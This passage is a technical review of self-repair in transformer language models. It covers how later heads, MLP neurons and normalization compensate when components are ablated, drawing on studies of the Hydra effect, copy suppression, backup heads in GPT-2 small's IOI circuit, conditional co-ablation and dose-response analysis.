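One response is to define direct and indirect effects so that no interaction is left over. Kawakami and Tian (2026) argue for this in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* with an example about smoking. Suppose that a person's blood pressure *M* equals the amount they smoke, *X*, and that their degree of heart disease is *X* × *M*. When *X* rises from 0 to 1, heart disease also rises from 0 to 1. Holding blood pressure at 0 would prevent the whole increase, so smoking more appears to harm the heart only indirectly, through blood pressure. When *X* falls from 1 back to 0, heart disease falls to 0 even if blood pressure is held at 1, so smoking less appears to help the heart only directly.

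Kawakami and Tian avoid this by dividing the change in *X* into very small steps. They calculate the direct and indirect effects of each step, then add up each kind separately. In the example, both effects are 0.5 for an increase and −0.5 for a decrease, and they always sum to the total effect.

The method needs a treatment with continuous or at least ordered values, but no sentence lies halfway between one about Mary and one about Alice. A researcher could change the activations gradually instead, but the split would then depend on the route they took. The even split also discards information. Gate has the same structure as the smoking example, so the method would give *A* a share of 2 out of 4. It would also give *A* 2 in a network where *A* simply added 2 to the score, whereas in Gate *A* contributes nothing alone and the score falls to zero without it.

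Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction. They concede that a modular description of a component would have to control for it, but the methods guaranteed to do so require a search over combinations of components, which is impractical in large models. Methods that need less computation miss some heads. Denoising removes the interaction but also misses nearly all of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Choosing more similar prompts shrinks the interaction. But when the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26, even with noising. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses new names.

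For a researcher studying a language model, reporting the interaction seems the better choice. It takes only one extra run per component and prompt pair, and it distinguishes what a head can supply alone from what the model loses without it, which differ for most of the IOI circuit. Its main limitation is that it doesn't show where the interaction arises. The −2.281 for head 9.9 combines the effects of every non-linear step after the head, including later heads that respond to the change and the final normalization, and the four runs can't separate these effects.

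## Tracing the gap between direct and total effects

To separate the responses of later components, researchers can measure what every component contributes to the answer before and after an ablation:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, and save each component's contribution to the score along with the normalization scale σ.
2. Ablate the chosen component and run the prompt again. Recalculate every contribution, still dividing by the saved σ.
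3. For each later component, subtract the old contribution from the new one.
4. Add up these changes.

The score is a sum of contributions, so anything that restores it has to appear either as a change in some component's contribution or as a change in σ. This gives

total effect = direct effect − sum of the changes − effect of the new σ

In the toy network Backup, *A*'s direct effect is 4. Removing *A* raises *B*'s contribution from 0 to 3, which leaves a total effect of 1. When the removal mostly deprives later components of an input they needed, the sum of the changes in their contributions is negative, and the total effect is larger than the direct effect.

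Dividing one component's change by the sum of all the components' changes gives its share of the compensation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, did this for GPT-2 small and found that the two negative name movers supply 39% of the compensation for the name movers. The shares add up to 100%, but a single share can be negative or above 100% because some components change in the opposite direction to the sum.

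### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues carried out the first full study of this kind on their 32-layer Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and scored the model by the logit of its top answer minus the average logit of all tokens. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn at the last position, replacing the layer's output with the one it produced on another prompt. Results from a single replacement were noisy, so they averaged over 15 replacements.

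McGrath and colleagues found that the direct effects they measured often exceeded the total effects because later layers changed after an ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

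They then compared direct effects with compensation across all the prompts, fitting a straight line for each attention layer. The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how predictable the compensation is. The slope, which measures the fraction of the lost contribution that the model restores, was below 1 at every layer after layer 13. In the middle layers, the model restored about 70%, so removing a middle layer that adds 2 to the answer's score lowers the score by about 0.6.

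The relationship does not hold in the early layers, which have almost no direct effect to restore, or in the last layers, which have few components after them that could restore theirs.

The source of the compensation also changes with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, later attention layers supplied much of it. When they ablated layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less than before. The study's closest fit is therefore at a layer where the name "Hydra" hardly applies, since few other attention heads compensated for the lost ones.

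McGrath and colleagues describe the two kinds of response with a pair of toy equations. Let *u* be the input, let a component output *x* = *u*, and let the score be

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

They ask which functions *f* leave *y* unchanged when a researcher sets *x* to 0, and give two answers:

- Erasure: *f* = −*x*
- Self-repair: *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise

With *u* = 4, the two networks compare as follows:

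| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| *f* in the intact network | −4 | 0 |
| *f* after setting *x* to 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Change in *f* | 4 | 4 |
| Score before and after | 0 | 4 |
| Direct effect of *x* | 4 | 4 |
| Total effect of *x* | 0 | 0 |

The compensation is 4 in both networks, even though the self-repair network replaces a lost answer and the erasure network never produced one. To distinguish them, a researcher has to look at *f*'s contribution in the intact network as well as how much that contribution changed.

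Erasure is common in ordinary runs of some models. Patrawala and colleagues intervened on models such as Llama 3.1 8B and found that the more a layer writes, the more strongly the next layer's output opposes it. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's opposing output, even if no other component replaces the ablated layer's contribution.

### Single heads on ordinary text

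Because whole layers are large targets and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on ordinary text, using several model families. For the Pythia models, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the models' training dataset. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They define self-repair as the direct effect minus the total effect, in the sign convention used here. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

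An attention head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" focuses on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. In all the model families it tested, ablating a head in the later layers often had a smaller total effect than the head's direct effect. The rest of the model usually made up for only part of the head's contribution, leaving a small but noticeable loss.

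Self-repair also varied widely from token to token. For a single head in Pythia-410M, the model sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes far more than the head had contributed, so that it did better without the head. Head 20.14 had sizeable direct effects, but these did not predict how much the logit would change after ablation. Ablating single heads did not give cleaner results than ablating layers, although Rushing and Nanda had thought it might. They reject any simple rule such as "late heads are self-repaired by 70%". The 70% from the Chinchilla study is best read as an average for middle layers on factual prompts.

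### How much normalization restores

Part of the repair comes from the final normalization, because removing a head often lowers σ and so amplifies every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda measured this part by subtracting the changes in the contributions of later heads and MLP layers from the total repair. The remainder averaged about 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers.

The 30% is a share of the direct effect, although the paper also describes it as a share of the repair. If the model restored half of a direct effect, 30% of that effect would be 60% of the repair. Rushing and Nanda limited the value for each token to between 0% and 100%, because a few extreme values would otherwise have dominated the average. This can raise the average. For example, values of 100% and −100% average to 0%, but the average is 50% once the negative value becomes 0%. Rushing and Nanda treat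 the 30% as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate of its size.

Other measurements are smaller. In six Pythia models that had each lost about 0.8 of direct contribution on IOI prompts, Gupta and colleagues found that normalization restored between 1% and 15% of the loss. The choice of score probably explains part of the difference. Rushing and Nanda scored the correct token's logit, while Gupta and colleagues scored a logit difference of about 4. Rescaling has less effect on a logit difference because it is usually smaller than the correct token's logit.

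Normalization can also be a confounder when a researcher wants to know whether one particular component responded. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge whether a statement is true. They changed the signal in one or two important neurons and measured how the effects of later components changed. If nothing but the scale had changed, a component's effect would have gone from *E* to *gE*, where *g* is the old scale divided by the new one. Rescaling can therefore account for a change of

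(*g* − 1) · *E*

In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's effect on true statements went from −1.42 to +1.22 under the strongest intervention, a change of 2.64. With *g* at 0.926, rescaling accounts for 0.105 of this change, or 4%. The highest share among the three neurons checked this way was 4.5%. Rescaling also can't explain the change of sign, because *g* is always positive.

These results are compatible with those of Rushing and Nanda, because a small change of scale can restore a noticeable part of the score by amplifying everything at once, while accounting for little of the change in any one component. Gong and colleagues likewise found that most of the backups' growth in GPT-2 small remained when they froze the normalization.

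Researchers can also remove the influence of σ. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats σ as a constant when computing gradients, because ordinary gradients include the rescaling and so understate a component's importance. Baroni and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 to work without normalization. These models allow a cleaner test, since any compensation in them has to come from other components.

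### Neurons that reduce their opposition

Rushing and Nanda also examined which neurons in the last MLP layer contribute to its part of the repair. They describe a mechanism like the erasure in the toy equations, in which some neurons read a head's output and counteract it, so ablating the head also removes their counteracting effect.

They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M and selected the tokens for which the last MLP layer compensated the most. For each token, they then found the neuron whose contribution rose the most. This neuron had usually been suppressing the correct token and did so less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole usually supported the token.

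A few neurons often made a large difference. In over 40% of cases, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in a Llama-7B MLP layer restored at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8. The neurons that restored the most varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

The selection method probably exaggerates this pattern. The largest of 11,008 changes will tend to be large even if many of the changes are random. Choosing the neuron with the biggest rise also favours neurons that started low, so some of those chosen would start negative anyway. Rushing and Nanda warn that these neurons are only part of the explanation. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the layer hardly change. The other 40% change by small amounts that mostly cancel, but the absolute values of these changes add up to a considerable total. The rises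 in the top few neurons can therefore exceed the whole repair.

It is unclear why models compensate, since nobody ablates their components during ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that components occasionally break by accident during training, which favors networks that can compensate. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer corrects the errors that remain in the residual stream. If an early head fails to copy a name, the stream still indicates that a name is needed, and a later head can supply it. As evidence, they added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to that head's own input, and its contribution fell. The head's output may therefore also signal that its task is complete. They also give evidence against the idea. Induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have replacements, and the S-inhibition heads belong to a longer circuit that later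 layers could not easily repeat.

### An exact account of the damage

Gupta and colleagues put all these responses into one equation. They removed retrieval heads, which copy the correct name on IOI prompts as the name movers do, and measured five quantities:

- The deficit *D* is the direct contribution that the targeted heads lose.
- The harm *H* is the fall in the logit difference.
- The release *R* is the rise in the contribution of the copy-suppression heads, which normally write against the correct name.
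- The backup response *B* is the net rise in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- The normalization change *N* is the part of the change in the score that these contributions, measured at the clean σ, leave unexplained.

Then

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

When the researchers set the heads to zero, *D* is the heads' joint direct effect and *H* is their total effect, so *D* − *H* is the total repair. The equation is exact by definition because *N* is whatever remains after the other terms, so the findings are the sizes of the terms.

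In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten retrieval heads with the largest contributions led to 0.97 logits of repair. Release supplied 0.32 and the backup response supplied 0.51, which leaves

*N* = 0.97 − 0.32 − 0.51 = 0.14

Other components therefore supplied about 53% of the repair, released suppression 33% and normalization 14%.

The copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41 in the intact model, so release can add at most 0.41 unless these heads start increasing the logit difference in favor of the correct name. After ten ablations, their negative effect had already shrunk by more than three-quarters. The backup response has no such limit, and it was at least twice as large as the release once the researchers had removed twenty or more heads.

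### The same damage in larger models

Gupta and colleagues used the same method to test whether larger models repair themselves better. Removing the same number of heads from each model would not be a fair test, because ten heads contributed anywhere from 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model. They therefore ablated more and more heads in each Pythia model and estimated the harm when the deficit reached 0.5 logits.

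| At a deficit of 0.5 | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Released suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Backup response and normalization | about 0.18 | about 0.07 |
| Harm | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |

The 410M model recovered to slightly above its original score, while the 12B model recovered only about a quarter of its loss. The copy-suppression heads explain much of this difference. They lowered the logit difference by 1.1 in the intact 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model had much less suppression to lose.

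The results for the models between these two are less clear-cut. For each of the six models in the freezing experiment, the next table gives each term as a percentage of the model's deficit, with all other components free to respond.

| Model | Release | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 73 | 21 | −1 | 15 | −8 |
| 1B | −6 | 139 | −11 | 6 | −28 |
| 1.4B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
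| 2.8B | 19 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 54 |
| 6.9B | 13 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 68 |
| 12B | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 68 |

Repair fell abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B. The three smaller models restored everything, while the three larger ones restored between a third and a half. At 410M, most of the repair was released suppression. At 1B and 1.4B, almost none of it was, and other heads made the repair instead.

Because one head can supply most of a model's backup response, as it does in the 1B model, retraining a model might give a different result. Gupta and colleagues had only one training run for each size, so their error estimates describe variation between prompts, not between training runs. The difference between small and large models is clear in this family, but six models are too few to establish how repair depends on size.

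They suggest that small models overshoot and then correct for it. To test this, they used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream after each layer. In the four smaller models, the correct name's average lead over the repeated name rose above its final value before falling back. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the end. Small models might therefore need more suppression, which an ablation can then release. Overshoot and suppression tended to develop together during training, although this doesn't show that one caused the other. The overshoot also depends on the score, since it disappeared in every model when the researchers compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of the repeated name.

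*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It ablates the five strongest induction heads in several models and measures how much of each model's gain on repeated blocks of random tokens is lost. The loss was as high as 63.7%, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. The paper describes these two as extreme cases of compensation, but the figures are total effects, and five heads are a smaller part of a larger model. Without knowing the heads' direct effects, we can't tell whether other heads compensated for them or whether they contributed little to begin with.

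### Damaging heads without removing them

The compensation might be a reaction to the unnatural state ablation creates. Gupta and colleagues also damaged the retrieval heads by quantization, a common way to shrink models by storing their weights less precisely. They left the heads running but rounded their weights to 4-bit numbers, which allow at most 16 different values.

In Pythia-410M, ten quantized heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the model restored 1.16, or 68% of the loss. This shows that compensation can occur while the damaged heads are still working. It doesn't indicate how well a carefully compressed model would perform, because the researchers deliberately used a poor rounding scheme to cause this much damage.

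They compared model sizes using a better rounding scheme, choosing the number of heads in each model to bring the deficit close to 0.5. The harm rose from 55% of the deficit at 410M to 91% at 12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% at 125M to 98% at 6.7B, which is the best evidence that the pattern extends beyond Pythia.

The 410M result also shows that the amount of repair depends on the kind of damage. At a deficit of about 0.5, the model fully made up for ablated heads but restored less than half of the loss from quantized ones. One possible reason is that careful rounding harms each head only slightly, so the researchers had to quantize many heads to reach the same deficit. In the 2.8B model, even quantizing 170 heads did not produce that deficit. Rounding errors from so many heads could disturb later components in ways that the heads' direct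 contributions don't reflect.

Gupta and colleagues also removed half of the heads in each model, including many of the most important retrieval heads. Repair again declined with model size. When they chose the heads at random, repair showed no clear trend and averaged close to zero. Removing half of the heads also removes many that might have compensated for the loss.

### What a changed contribution leaves open

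A change in a component's contribution doesn't show why the component changed. In the Pythia models, for example, the accounting gives the size of the backups' response but not its cause. Gupta and colleagues had to cut the direct path from the retrieval heads to the backups to show that losing this input was not enough to trigger the response.

Two measurements also can't show the shape of a response. In Backup, *B* = max(0, 3 − *A*) on the clean input, so *B* contributes nothing until *A* falls below 3. Another component might follow the rule *B* = 3 − ¾*A* and respond to every change in *A*. Both contribute 0 when *A* is 4 and 3 when *A* is 0, so ablating *A* gives identical results. But when *A* is 2, the first contributes 1 and the second 1.5. Ahmad and colleagues criticize earlier studies of self-repair on these grounds, and they vary the signal in steps instead of deleting it. Intermediate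 values also help determine whether a component is a dormant backup or consistently pushes against the answer.

Like direct logit attribution, the accounting attributes the effect to whichever component finally writes to the answer, even if that component's contribution rose only because another component influenced it. Ahmad and colleagues add that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, which they think is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. Erasure is a further problem, because later heads may largely cancel a component's increased contribution, as they do the contributions that Janiak and colleagues found in GELU-4L.

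Large changes in opposite directions can add up to a small sum. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) gives an example from intact models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In one 410M model, removing the heads that write the correct label lowered its score by 0.25, removing those that oppose it raised the score by 0.29, and removing both sets changed almost nothing. Responses to damage could cancel in the same way, which may be why the net response of the other heads in Pythia-12B understated how much they protected the answer. Researchers can check for cancellation without extra runs by separately adding up the rises and the falls they have already measured.

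## Telling a dormant backup from a standing opponent

Suppose a researcher ablates component *A*, and the contribution of a later component *B* rises by 3. *B* may be a dormant backup, which adds nothing until *A* fails, or it may be a standing opponent, which subtracts from the answer whenever *A* contributes to it and subtracts less once *A* is gone. In this table, *A* contributes 4 to the answer in the intact network, and *B* follows one of three rules.

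| *B* | Rule | *B* when *A* = 4 | *B* when *A* = 2 | *B* when *A* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold backup | max(0, 3 − *A*) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Graded backup | 3 − ¾*A* | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Opponent | −¾*A* | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |

*A* has a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of 1 in all three networks, so you can't tell from *A*'s own effects which kind of *B* a network has. With either backup, the intact network scores 4, and removing *A* lowers that to 3. With the opponent, the intact network scores 1, and removing *A* lowers that to 0. Someone trying to remove a behaviour from a model would have to remove the backups too, whereas removing an opponent would strengthen the behaviour.

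If *B* is the opponent, its contribution in the intact run is negative, which distinguishes it from the two backups. The same check separates erasure from self-repair in McGrath and colleagues' toy equations. Telling the two backups apart requires setting *A* to an intermediate value, which a single ablation does not do.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood opponent is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. McDougall and colleagues call its behavior copy suppression, which they define as a later head lowering the score of a token that earlier components predict and that has already appeared in the text. This prevents the mistake in the title of an accompanying post by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, *All's Fair in Love and Love* (2023), where a model that copies too readily repeats "love" instead of predicting "war".

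Copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of head 10.7's impact, and McDougall and colleagues found that it is the head's main role on ordinary text as well as on IOI prompts. Copy suppression also improves the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it. When the name movers are removed, the prediction is weaker and the head suppresses it less. The head follows the same rule in both cases, and no component has to detect the removal. Rushing and Nanda describe the circuit's backup behaviour as partly a by-product of copy suppression. Copy suppression can explain only part of the backup, since the two negative name movers supply 39% of the compensation. It is not known why models form such heads, although McDougall and colleagues also found them in models trained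 without dropout.

Head 10.7's contribution can change from negative to positive, whereas having less to suppress would only raise it to zero. This is possibly because the logit difference also includes the wrong name. If the damaged model starts to predict "John", the same rule makes the head suppress "John", which increases the lead of "Mary".

### Ablating each head twice

Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find backups for a known set of components, which they call the primary set. It works as follows:

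1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the whole primary set.
3. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate again and measure the further change.
4. Score the candidate by the size of the second change minus the size of the first.

In the toy networks, ablating either backup changes the score by 0 when *A* is present and by 3 when it is absent. For the opponent, the changes are 3 and 0. The growth is therefore positive for a backup and negative for a pure opponent.

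Gong and colleagues measure the size of a change over the whole vocabulary, so they don't need to know the correct answer. If ablating a head changes the logit of token *i* by *v*ᵢ, and the intact model gives that token probability *p*ᵢ, then

size = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)², where *v̄* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

This is the variance of the logit changes, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. A change that raises every logit by the same amount correctly has a size of zero, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

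The documented backups in GPT-2 small show the expected pattern as a group. Ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups alone lowers it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven together lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects.

### How an intact network can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score based only on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it in the intact model. The proof constructs a network with a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*. Both have an activation of 1. Let *q* be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the logits be

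base + [*q* + (1 − *q*) · *b*] · *w*

where *w* is the change in the logits that favours the answer. With the primary set present, the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is. Ablating *b* does nothing, and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero. The same is true of *n*, which does not appear in the formula, so any such score has to rank the two equally. Without the primary set, the bracket equals *b*. Ablating *b* now removes *w* entirely, while ablating *n* still does nothing.

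In this example the backup's activation stays at 1, but the output's dependence on it changes. A head's ablation effect can therefore grow even though the head itself has not responded. To find out whether it responded, a researcher also has to compare its output before and after.

The proof shows that a hidden backup is possible, but real backups may not be hidden this well. It also covers only those three kinds of information, and the documented backups in GPT-2 small leave other traces in the intact model. They attend to "Mary" from the last position about six times as strongly as other heads do, and their outputs tend to be larger when the name movers' outputs are larger.

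### Recovering the documented backups

To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight documented backups placed. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
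| Best attribution score from the intact model (GradDrop) | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth from the first condition to the second | 0.941 |
| Growth, with normalization frozen | 0.983 |

Removing the name movers does not isolate the backups, because heads that matter both with and without the name movers still rank high. Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model removes these heads from the top of the ranking. Freezing normalization improves the ranking further, mainly by reducing the growth in other heads' effects, so rescaling had been obscuring the backups rather than creating them.

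The ranking depends on which heads are missing. To test whether damage in general could explain the result, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

The labels are less reliable, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by how much they affected the answer after the name movers were knocked out, using a cutoff they called arbitrary. Ranking heads by the rise in their direct contribution reproduces the list even better, with an AUC of 0.971. But that ranking often selected head 10.7 in the freezing test, so a method can match the list closely and still mix an opponent with the backups.

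Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to "Mary" and would copy the name, but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation recovered these five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating heads in the intact model.

Outside this circuit the evidence is weaker. Twelve further tests, across four kinds of primary set, compared each head's growth with the damage caused by stopping that head from responding. The two agreed in direction in eleven tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Growth is a reasonable way to choose heads for closer study, but it doesn't reliably measure how much each one compensates.

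### An ablation as one dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like self-repair is a fixed response that was already operating before the ablation. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict.

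Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it. Let *m* be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. A dose λ sets the neuron to

*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2) · Δ

A dose of +1 is the clean value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the partner's value. Any replacement value *v* corresponds to the dose

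λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On a scale where the true statement's activation is a dose of 1 and the partner's is −1, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well beyond swapping in the partner's value. If the two activations were 3 and −1, setting the neuron to zero would be a dose of only −½. Zero ablation can therefore be a different intervention on every prompt, although researchers report it as a single intervention.

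The researchers then measured what later units (neurons, or single directions within heads and MLP layers) contributed at each dose. They replaced a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the lead of the correct verdict fell. They found that a unit's contribution approximately follows a straight line:

contribution = own + gain × λ

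"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core is at its midpoint, where it favours neither verdict. The gain is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative gain, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive gain is a relay.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for other units, because the researchers selected these for writing words such as "true" or "false". One neuron in the Mistral model almost exactly matches the opponent in the toy table. Its own term averages −0.39 and its gain is −0.40, so the line gives −0.79 in the clean run and about zero after a full swap.

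Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The median prediction error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is evidence against a sharp switch in most of these units. A gentle curve through the same three points predicted the new results better, so the responses may not be exactly straight. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the lines no longer fit.

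They also found some evidence that the gains come from the model's weights. A unit's gain tends to be larger when its input weights align more closely with the direction in which the core writes (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82). But this alignment predicts the unit's effect in the clean run about equally well, so it is not specific evidence about compensation.

### The IOI heads on the same scale

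Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core, and made the partner prompt by swapping the two names. Ten heads in the published circuit are in later layers and could respond. The responses of seven of them followed a straight line with a reliable gain, and all seven gains were negative.

Two of the other three, 10.1 and 10.6, had gains too small to distinguish from zero. The third, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response. When the researchers added head 10.7 to the core, which stopped 10.7 from responding freely, the curve became almost straight and the gain nearly quadrupled. Head 11.10 therefore seems to respond to the name movers largely through 10.7. A bend in a head's response may come from another component responding at the same time rather than from a switch in the head itself.

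A negative gain means only that a head's contribution rises when the name movers weaken, which is true of any component that compensates for them. The negative gains therefore do not show that all seven heads oppose the answer, and one of the seven, head 10.0, is itself a name mover. Whether a head opposes the answer in the intact model depends on own plus gain, the line's value at a dose of +1.

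Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly measure each head's cross-interaction with the three name movers, which is the change in the head's effect when the name movers are noised too. This resembles the growth score of Gong and colleagues, but it applies only to the logit difference and keeps the sign. The next table lists these effects beside the gains.

| Head | Description by Wang and colleagues | Gain | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers noised |
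|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| 11.2 | Backup that writes towards "John" | −0.127 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 10.2 | Backup that writes both names | −0.084 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 11.9 | Backup that writes both names | −0.018 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| 10.10 | Backup that resembles a name mover | −0.018 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 10.6 | Backup that resembles a name mover | −0.012 (unreliable) | +0.18 | +0.27 |
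| 10.1 | Backup that resembles a name mover | −0.004 (unreliable) | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 9.0 | Backup that resembles a name mover | Not applicable | −0.02 | −0.02 |

(The remaining backup, 9.7, goes from +0.34 to +0.36. It and 9.0 are in the same layer as the core, so the dose experiment could not reach them.)

Head 10.2 comes closest to what Wang and colleagues meant by a backup, because its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 resemble name movers, but their effects hardly change, so a head's resemblance to the component it supposedly replaces is poor evidence that it is a backup.

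Head 11.2 is listed as a backup, but in the intact model it behaves like an opponent. Its effect changes sign when the heads it backs up are removed. A measure of size alone would show only a drop from 0.36 to 0.24, so the head would seem to become less important when it had actually switched from opposing to supporting. The score used by Gong and colleagues has this weakness in principle, although it covers the whole vocabulary and may still detect such a head.

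The two sets of measurements broadly agree. The three heads with the largest gains in the table also have the largest cross-interactions. The measurements differ on head 10.6, whose effect rises by 0.10 although its gain is unreliable. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the experiments used different corrupted prompts and the dose experiment left name mover 10.0 free to respond. An unchanged total effect doesn't prove that a head's output stayed the same, because other components could have offset a change.

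### Whether the accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe dormant components that become active after an ablation, while Ahmad and colleagues say that the ablation releases a response that was already there. A component can fit both explanations, though they seem to conflict.

If *A* is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on its partner, the graded backup from the first table contributes 0, 1.5 and 3 at doses of +1, 0 and −1. Its own term is therefore 1.5 and its gain is −1.5, so the two cancel exactly in the clean run. Ablating this component has no effect in the intact network but has a larger effect once *A* is gone, so conditional co-ablation identifies it as a dormant backup. Its contribution also follows the straight line at every dose, so the dose experiment identifies it as a counterweight. Both descriptions are correct, because the component contributes nothing in the clean run but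 is always sensitive to *A*.

The accounts make different predictions only about a component with a threshold. At a dose of +½, *A* is 3. The threshold backup still contributes nothing, while the graded one contributes 0.75. Slightly weakening the primary components is therefore enough to reveal their backups if responses are graded, but not if there is a threshold.

Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps, so their data are relevant here. The table gives averages for the eight documented backups.

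| Share of the name movers' output removed | Size of the backups' output, relative to intact | Further loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures rise in nearly equal steps from the first quarter onwards, as they would if the response were graded. These backups are not fully dormant, since ablating one already worsens the intact model's performance by 0.047. But the averages could also rise in a nearly straight line if each head switched on at a different threshold, or if a single head's threshold varied between prompts.

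The evidence from GPT-2 small so far favours graded responses over sudden switches. It does not support treating every responding head as an opponent. Head 10.7 opposes the answer, and 11.2 does until the name movers are ablated, but 10.2 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and helps after the ablation.

### Deciding a new case

For a component whose contribution rises after an ablation, these experiments suggest the following procedure:

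1. Measure the effect of ablating the component in the intact model, and keep the sign.
2. Remove the primary set and measure the effect again, then repeat both measurements with normalization frozen.
3. Remove other sets that do similar damage. If the component responds to those as well, it is not a specific backup for the primary set.
4. Compare the component's own output before and after the removal, in case only the use that later components make of it has changed.
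5. Vary the primary signal between its clean and corrupted values, with several doses close to the clean end. Fit both a straight line and a curve with a threshold to some of the doses, and test them on the rest.
6. Repeat the fifth step on individual prompts, since averaging can smooth out a threshold.
7. If the response bends, hold other responding components fixed and see whether it straightens, as it did for head 11.10.

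The results then point to a role:

| Effect in the intact model | Effect after removing the primary set | Response in between | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | About zero | Graded | Standing opponent |
| Negative | Positive | Graded | Opponent that becomes a backup |
| About zero | Positive | Graded from the first small dose | Silent backup with a standing response |
| About zero | Positive | Flat at first, then rising | Backup with a threshold |
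| Positive | Larger | Graded | Active contributor that also compensates |
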